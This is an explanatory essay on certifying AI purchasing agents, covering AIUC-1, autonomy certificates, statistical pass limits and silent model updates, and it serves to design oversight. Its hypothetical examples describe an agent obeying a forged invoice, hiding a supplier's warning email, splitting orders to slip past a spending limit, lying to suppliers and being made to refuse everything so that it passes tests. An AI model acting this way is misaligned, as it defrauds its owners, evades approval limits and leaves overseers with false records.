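Finding one company to answer for the purchasing agent would be harder. One firm trains the model, another builds the harness, and the customer writes the purchasing policy and sets the permissions, whereas a passenger can't rewrite a driverless car's instructions. Interface calls this division of responsibility the "many hands" problem. If the agent pays a fraudster because the customer's policy instructed it to trust emailed bank details, the developer can fairly argue that the customer is at fault.

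### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permission to run driverless cars in California in October 2023. Early that month in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a safe response to trouble, but the car had not detected that she was underneath it.

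On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for its public service. The department said the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended when the car stopped, before the dragging. Cruise maintained it had shown the full video. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over crash reports that left out the dragging.

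The crash showed a specific fault in Cruise's car, which could move off with someone trapped beneath it. A single crash could not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers on average. IIHS later counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars, but couldn't calculate a rate without the mileage. Regulators needed a complete account of the crash to recognise the fault. A company can defeat the purpose of mandatory reporting by describing the start of an incident accurately and omitting what happened next. Reporting rules should therefore require the full record, including everything the machine did after its first mistake.

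The same rule would suit the purchasing agent. Suppose it sends $4,000 to a fraudster, then deletes the warning email from the real supplier because the order looks complete. A report that mentioned only the payment would show only that someone had deceived the agent. The company might then check bank details more carefully, but it wouldn't know that the agent also deletes warnings.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

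Driving is a bounded task. Streets vary widely, but the car always has to reach a destination, obey traffic law and avoid hitting anything. The purchasing agent's task is bounded too, because its claim lists the suppliers, goods and spending limit. A general office agent has no such list, and its developer can't write a safety case for all reasonably foreseeable conditions if the agent is sold as able to handle tasks nobody foresaw.

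Driverless vehicles can also be compared with human drivers. IIHS compared Waymo's 50 million miles with about 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places and years. Few companies know how often their buyers send an order to the wrong address, but they could find out by checking past orders. Checking 1,000 orders at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours and would be enough to compare error rates, but not rates of rare harm. For a general agent, the company would need a separate baseline for every kind of work, and some jobs, such as reading 10,000 supplier contracts overnight, may have no human equivalent.

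Harm from driverless vehicles is easier to count than harm from AI agents. Researchers disagree about which minor scrapes to include, but a broken leg is an injury under any definition. Interface points out that agents can cause harms that are immaterial or visible only across many cases. If an agent slightly favours suppliers whose websites it can read more easily, no single order is harmful, but some good suppliers may lose much of their business.

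Relying on road safety statistics also means assuming that the hazards mostly don't adapt. Other drivers make mistakes, but few study a robotaxi's software for weaknesses. Fraudsters, however, have a financial reason to study the purchasing agent. Once one finds a message that works, others can send it to every customer, so last year's good record may overstate the agent's safety this year.

In other respects, agents are easier to test than vehicles. The 2,995 clean runs that would support the purchasing agent's harm limit cost about $6,000 in computing, whereas 275 million miles of driving would cost $275 million even at $1 a mile. Every action the agent takes also passes through its harness, so a complete log costs little more than the storage.

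The developer of the purchasing agent could therefore collect more evidence about harmful orders in a few months than Waymo has collected about deaths in 200 million miles of driving. A developer claiming general autonomy would save much less, because building the task families costs more than running them.

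## Existing certificates for AI agents, and the terms a sound one would carry

No equivalent of a vehicle authority approves purchasing agents for unattended work, but a vendor may offer buyers a private certificate. Several vendors already hold one under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents. KPMG obtained one for its own agentic system and lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders.

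### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The document reproduces the standard's requirements. The 51 in force fall into six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Most call for a safeguard, a written policy or a record, such as a plan for security breaches or a log of the agent's actions.

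AIUC illustrates the evidence with the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The developer shows the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the limits on its transactions and the records of its tool calls. Outside testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority. An assessor could check the purchasing agent's $5,000 limit in the same way.

Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months.

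| Requirement | What testers try to make the agent do | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Follow malicious instructions | Obey a line in an invoice that gives a new bank account |
| C010 | Produce harmful output, including deception | Lie to a supplier about a rival's price |
| C011 | Leave its subject | Give an employee medical advice |
| C012 | Cause other harms listed for this agent | Split an $8,000 order in two |
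| D002 | Make things up | Confirm a delivery date that no supplier gave |
| D004 | Misuse its tools | Open the payroll records |

None of the 51 requirements sets a minimum share of tasks the agent must complete correctly, or a maximum rate of harm. Some human oversight is also optional, including flagging risky outputs for review and letting people intervene in real time. Two certified purchasing agents could therefore work at different levels of autonomy, and a buyer couldn't tell from the certificate alone which was more autonomous.

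### Who does what, and how often

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes an assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the developer's safeguards and paperwork, helps the developer close them, and then runs the technical tests. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate.

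Schellman was the first firm authorized to act as an auditor. BSI, a British standards and certification company, has a similar role. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that it audits the developer's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, another audit firm, says auditors also review production code, configuration and logs. AIUC fully accredited Sensiba after watching it audit Cresta, a customer-service platform.

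The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results too. Zeltser also notes that the standard doesn't define an agent, which lets vendors choose what they submit for certification. A vendor could certify a simple agent that looks up prices and advertise the certificate beside another agent that places orders. A buyer should ask which tools, model versions and data the auditor examined.

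### What 5,000 passed attacks would show

AIUC's technical tests are mostly simulated attacks, which Schellman says come from real incidents. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that there are over 5,000 of these attacks and that the list changes every quarter.

Suppose the purchasing agent withstands 5,000 attacks without a failure. If the attacks were drawn independently from a larger set, the zero-failure bound puts the agent's failure rate on that set at no more than about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, with 95% confidence, which would be a strong result.

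But the attacks may not be independent. A catalogue of 5,000 could consist of 50 basic tricks with 100 variations of each, and an agent that resists one forged invoice will probably resist another. If the results for variations of the same trick have a correlation of 0.3, the 5,000 attacks are equivalent to about 163 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 1.8%.

The test puts no upper limit on the agent's failure rate for attacks outside the set. Suppose one real fraudster in ten uses a method missing from the catalogue, and the agent falls for it every time. The agent then fails at least 10% of real attacks, more than 160 times the rate a reader might infer from the perfect score.

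The certificate may also not require a perfect score. The published requirements don't state how many attacks can succeed before an agent fails, and under the guidance for B001, developers fix failures on a timetable that depends on their severity. If 5 of the 5,000 attacks had succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.21%, assuming independent draws. A buyer therefore needs to know how many attacks succeeded as well as how many were tried.

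Finally, an agent can resist attacks without being good at purchasing. An agent that refused every request would never pay a fraudster, invent a delivery date or open payroll records, but it would also fail to complete an ordinary order for packing tape. Developers who want to pass have a reason to make their agents more cautious, so the certifier should run ordinary orders alongside the attacks and publish both results.

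### Who gains when an agent passes

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps developers prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that combining these roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC has a reason to let agents pass, because it would earn little from a standard that few developers could meet. It also judges the results of its own advice. If AIUC helped the purchasing agent's developer write a rule against changed bank details, a successful fraud in the next test would reflect badly on both.

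The auditors have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Schellman says it only assesses companies and doesn't advise them, which removes one conflict of interest. But the vendor still chooses its auditor and can choose a more lenient one next year. Zeltser compares AIUC's position to that of the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the debt they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

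AIUC's founders reply that leniency would cost AIUC money, because losses on the agents it certifies would fall on it through its insurance business. The same argument appears in the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with Rajiv Dattani of AIUC and Danny Manimbo of Schellman. The episode's summary describes insurance through the Lloyd's of London insurance market as giving the tester "skin in the game".

The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. Suppose a weak agent adds $20,000 a year to expected claims, and the insurer raises the premium by $25,000. A company that paid the claims would gain only $5,000 and risk a much larger loss, while one that paid no claims and earned a 15% commission on the extra premium would gain $3,750 without that risk. A buyer should therefore ask what share of each claim AIUC pays.

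An insurer that pays every claim has a reason to measure risk accurately, but not necessarily to refuse risky agents, because it can charge more to insure them. It also has little financial interest in failures that the policy doesn't cover, such as an unhelpful agent wasting employees' time.

None of this means that AIUC's tests are lax. AIUC discloses its commercial interest, and in its submission it tells banks that certifications should inform, never replace, their own judgment. It could help settle the doubt by publishing how many applicants fail and how many claims certified agents lead to per task. It could also leave the advice on closing gaps to a separate firm.

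### Certificates for companies, and standards still in preparation

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC on a certification that the two organizations describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of AIUC-1 and SOC 2, a report by accountants on a service company's general controls.

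Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because they cover different risks. A vendor's agent might resist fraud while the vendor leaves customers' passwords on an unprotected server, or the reverse. The AICPA also governs SOC 2, so AIUC is no longer the only organization behind the result. But SOC 2 leaves out risks specific to agents, and AIUC-1 sets no success rate, so a buyer with both still doesn't know how often the purchasing agent orders the right goods.

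ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, certifies an organization's management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to govern AI. According to startiso's training course *Maintaining Compliance*, a certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second years. A company could follow all its procedures while one of its agents sent one order in fifty to the wrong warehouse. Good procedures should eventually catch that fault, but the certificate doesn't show that they have.

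ISO/IEC 42001 separates roles more clearly than AIUC-1. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Certifiers also answer to an outside accreditor. Schellman's accreditor was ANAB, an American board that neither wrote the standard nor sells insurance on the results. A certification scheme for agents could copy this arrangement, even though it would test something other than management systems.

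The US government has started work on standards for agents but has not created its own certificate. In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols for agents, and researching agents' security and identity. The launch came with a promise of research and guidelines, but no requirements that an agent could pass or fail. NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics helps testers measure an agent, but it doesn't set a pass mark either.

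None of these schemes certifies general autonomy. AIUC-1 covers identified agents in particular deployments, SOC 2 covers a vendor's controls, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organization. AIUC advises banks that a vendor's certificate doesn't by itself show that an agent is suitable for the bank's own systems. If a vendor cites one of these certificates as proof that its agent can handle any office work, the certifier hasn't tested that claim.

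### A certificate that limits autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that would cap the level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue it, and it would be valid only for the agent's current model, instructions, tools and environment.

To obtain one, the developer submits the agent and an autonomy case for the level it wants, structured like a safety case.

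| Part of the case | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Objective | A human buyer approves every order above $5,000, including orders that the agent splits |
| Argument | The purchasing system adds up each supplier's orders for the day and blocks anything over the limit without a buyer's signature |
| Evidence | The system's settings, proof that the agent can't change them, and the results of attempts to get round the block |
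| Scope | Version 3.2, connected to this purchasing system |

If the agent meets the objectives in the issuer's private tests, the developer receives a certificate for that level. Otherwise, the issuer explains the problem and asks for a new version of the agent or the case.

The issuer should record every attempt and draw new tests each time, so a developer can't resubmit the agent until it passes by luck.

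The certificate would be attached to the agent, where other agents and their developers could read it. Before accepting an order for $7,000, a supplier's sales agent could see from the certificate that the purchasing agent needs a buyer's approval, and ask for proof of it. Developers could also use the levels to plan systems of several agents. Feng and colleagues point out that if every agent is at level 1, they will all wait for someone to give them work, while a system of only level 5 agents may be hard to steer or audit.

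A change to the agent or its environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to repeat the procedure. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates. AIUC recommends retesting only the affected parts if the developer can show that the rest is unaffected. This works well when the purchasing agent's spending limit drops from $5,000 to $4,000, because testers can check separately that purchases over the new limit are blocked, but it works badly when the developer replaces the model, which can affect every decision the agent makes.

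The proposal is a good way to certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy, but an agent certified for level 5 could still order the wrong goods every day. A certificate for unattended purchasing also needs measured limits on mistakes and harm.

### A certificate for the purchasing agent

Suppose the audit confirms the developer's evidence. The agent got 18 of 2,995 orders wrong in the simulated test and completed 992 of 1,000 real orders correctly in the trial. It made no harmful orders in either. A certifier could then issue the following one-page certificate.

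| Term | What the certifier states |
|---|---|
| Agent | Version 3.2, with the model, tools, instructions, permissions and starting memory in the annex |
| Operating domain | Office and packaging supplies from 140 approved suppliers, at the company named in the annex |
| Level | Level 5 for orders up to $5,000 and level 4 above that, with a person as approver; same-day orders to one supplier count as one |
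| Result on simulated orders | At least 99.1% correct and at most 0.1% harmful |
| Result on real orders | At least 98.6% correct and at most 0.3% harmful |
| Basis of the limits | 95% confidence for each, assuming that orders fail independently; the annex defines "correct" and "harmful" |
| Exclusions | Other goods, suppliers and companies; price negotiation; attacks unlike those in the annex; any claim of general autonomy |
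| Monitoring | A buyer checks 40 random orders a week; the company reports all orders and harmful orders every month, and sends the full record of each harmful order within two working days |
| Suspension | After any harmful order, a buyer approves every order until the certifier has established the cause |
| Withdrawal | Four harmful orders in a block of 1,000; six wrong orders among 200 checked in a row; an order that gets round the limit; or a false report |
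| Expiry | Six months after issue, or as soon as anyone changes an item in the annex |

The developer claims that the agent gets at least 99% of orders right and does harm in at most one in 1,000. The simulated orders support both figures, but 1,000 real orders are too few, so the certificate doesn't repeat the claim. It shows the limits from the simulated and real orders separately, and a buyer can decide how far to trust the simulator. To establish the harm limit from real orders alone, the company would have to run the trial for about seven and a half weeks in total without a harmful order.

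The certificate should state the assumption of independence on its first page because the limits on harm depend heavily on it. A correlation of only 0.01 between harmful orders in the same week would raise the limit from 0.1% to 0.5% for the simulated orders and from 0.3% to 1.5% for the real ones.

The withdrawal rules allow for bad luck. An agent right at the limit, averaging one harmful order in 1,000, has about a 2% chance of at least four harmful orders in a block of 1,000. Over the ten blocks in six months, the chance rises to about 17%. That is high, but the developer can reduce it by building an agent that does better than the limit. Withdrawing the certificate after one harmful order would be much too strict, since an agent at the limit would average about ten in six months.

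The rule for wrong orders tests whether the agent has got worse. An agent that gets 99% of orders right has less than a 2% chance of making six or more mistakes in 200 checked orders. If its success rate falls to 95%, the chance is about 94%. Checking 40 orders a week takes the buyer a little under seven hours a week, and reaching 200 takes five weeks. A buyer that wants an earlier warning has to check more orders each week.

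The certifier should also keep a public register of the certificate's current status, because a vendor can leave a certificate on its website after the certifier has withdrawn it. AIUC suggests that an assurance record show whether a system is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. A buyer could look this up before renewing a contract.

### When a model changes without notice

The purchasing agent's developer rents its model from another company, which can change it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers make such changes without notice. If this provider does so, the agent placing orders is no longer the one described in the annex. The certificate then lapses under its own terms, but the developer, the customer and the certifier all still think it is valid.

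Quarterly testing leaves long gaps between outside checks. AIUC-1 has the developer document which changes need formal review and test those changes internally before release. This works for changes the developer makes, but the developer can't review a change it doesn't know about. An update made without the developer's knowledge the day after a quarterly test could affect about 5,200 of the purchasing agent's orders before the outside testers returned.

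The developer can reduce the risk by signing a contract to rent a dated version of the model that the provider promises not to alter, and to require notice before the provider withdraws it. AIUC lists these notification duties among the evidence that a bank might ask for. The certifier should make them a condition of the certificate, since a model's name alone doesn't identify it.

Regular testing can catch some of the changes a provider fails to report. Suppose the developer runs 200 simulated orders every Sunday, at $2 each, and investigates if six or more go wrong. At the agent's usual success rate of 99.2%, a false alarm would occur about once in three years. If an update lowers the success rate to 97%, the test has about a 55% chance of catching the change on the first Sunday and about an 80% chance of catching it by the second. These figures are for orders that succeed or fail independently.

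The same test would almost certainly miss a rise in harmful orders from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The developer should therefore also ask the model the same questions every week and compare its answers, because a change in wording or choice of suppliers may show up before a change in success rate. If the answers clearly differ, every order should need a buyer's approval until the provider explains the difference. If the provider confirms a new version, the developer needs new tests and a new certificate.

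### Whether certificates do more harm than good

A certificate can make buyers less careful. A manager who sees one may stop checking orders and never read the exclusions. If 200 companies rely on the same certified version, they share any fault that the certifier missed. A fraudster who found one message that exploits the fault could take $5,000 from each company, or $1 million in all. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence".

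Without a certificate, many companies would have to rely on the vendor's advertising, because they can't test an agent properly themselves. By sharing an assessment, they can pay for more tests than any one of them could afford. Certificates are dangerous mainly when they reduce the evidence to a badge. A buyer is less likely to stop checking if the certificate requires 40 checks a week to stay valid, although the certifier will have to confirm that somebody does them.

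Certificates also reward developers for passing tests, which isn't the same as building a good agent. A developer that knows which attacks the tests use can train the agent to resist those and neglect others. Changing the tests every quarter and keeping some of them private both help, but results from real use help more. A developer can't easily prepare an agent for a random sample of next month's orders, and it has a reason to care about results in use if the certifier can withdraw the certificate when they are poor.

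Some critics object to certifying such agents at all. Mitchell and others argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and a certificate could make an agent look acceptable when it should not have been built. A certifier that asks only whether an agent meets a standard assumes that some version of it should be in use.

Feng and colleagues, who propose autonomy certificates, partly share this concern. They write that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they suggest that careful development may be justified in a closed environment that protects the outside world. They can also imagine tasks so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse. An issuer of their certificate could also restrict autonomy by refusing level 5 and requiring a person to approve important actions.

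That reply is persuasive for the purchasing agent, which can do limited damage and whose owner can hand every order back to a buyer within minutes. It is less persuasive for an agent with a wide choice of tasks and tools, because its issuer can't list the harms to test for, and a ceiling is useful only if other software can enforce it. A company that earns its income from certificates also has little reason to declare a whole class of agents unfit to certify. Legislators are better placed to decide that, as they do when they set the conditions for driverless cars to use public roads.
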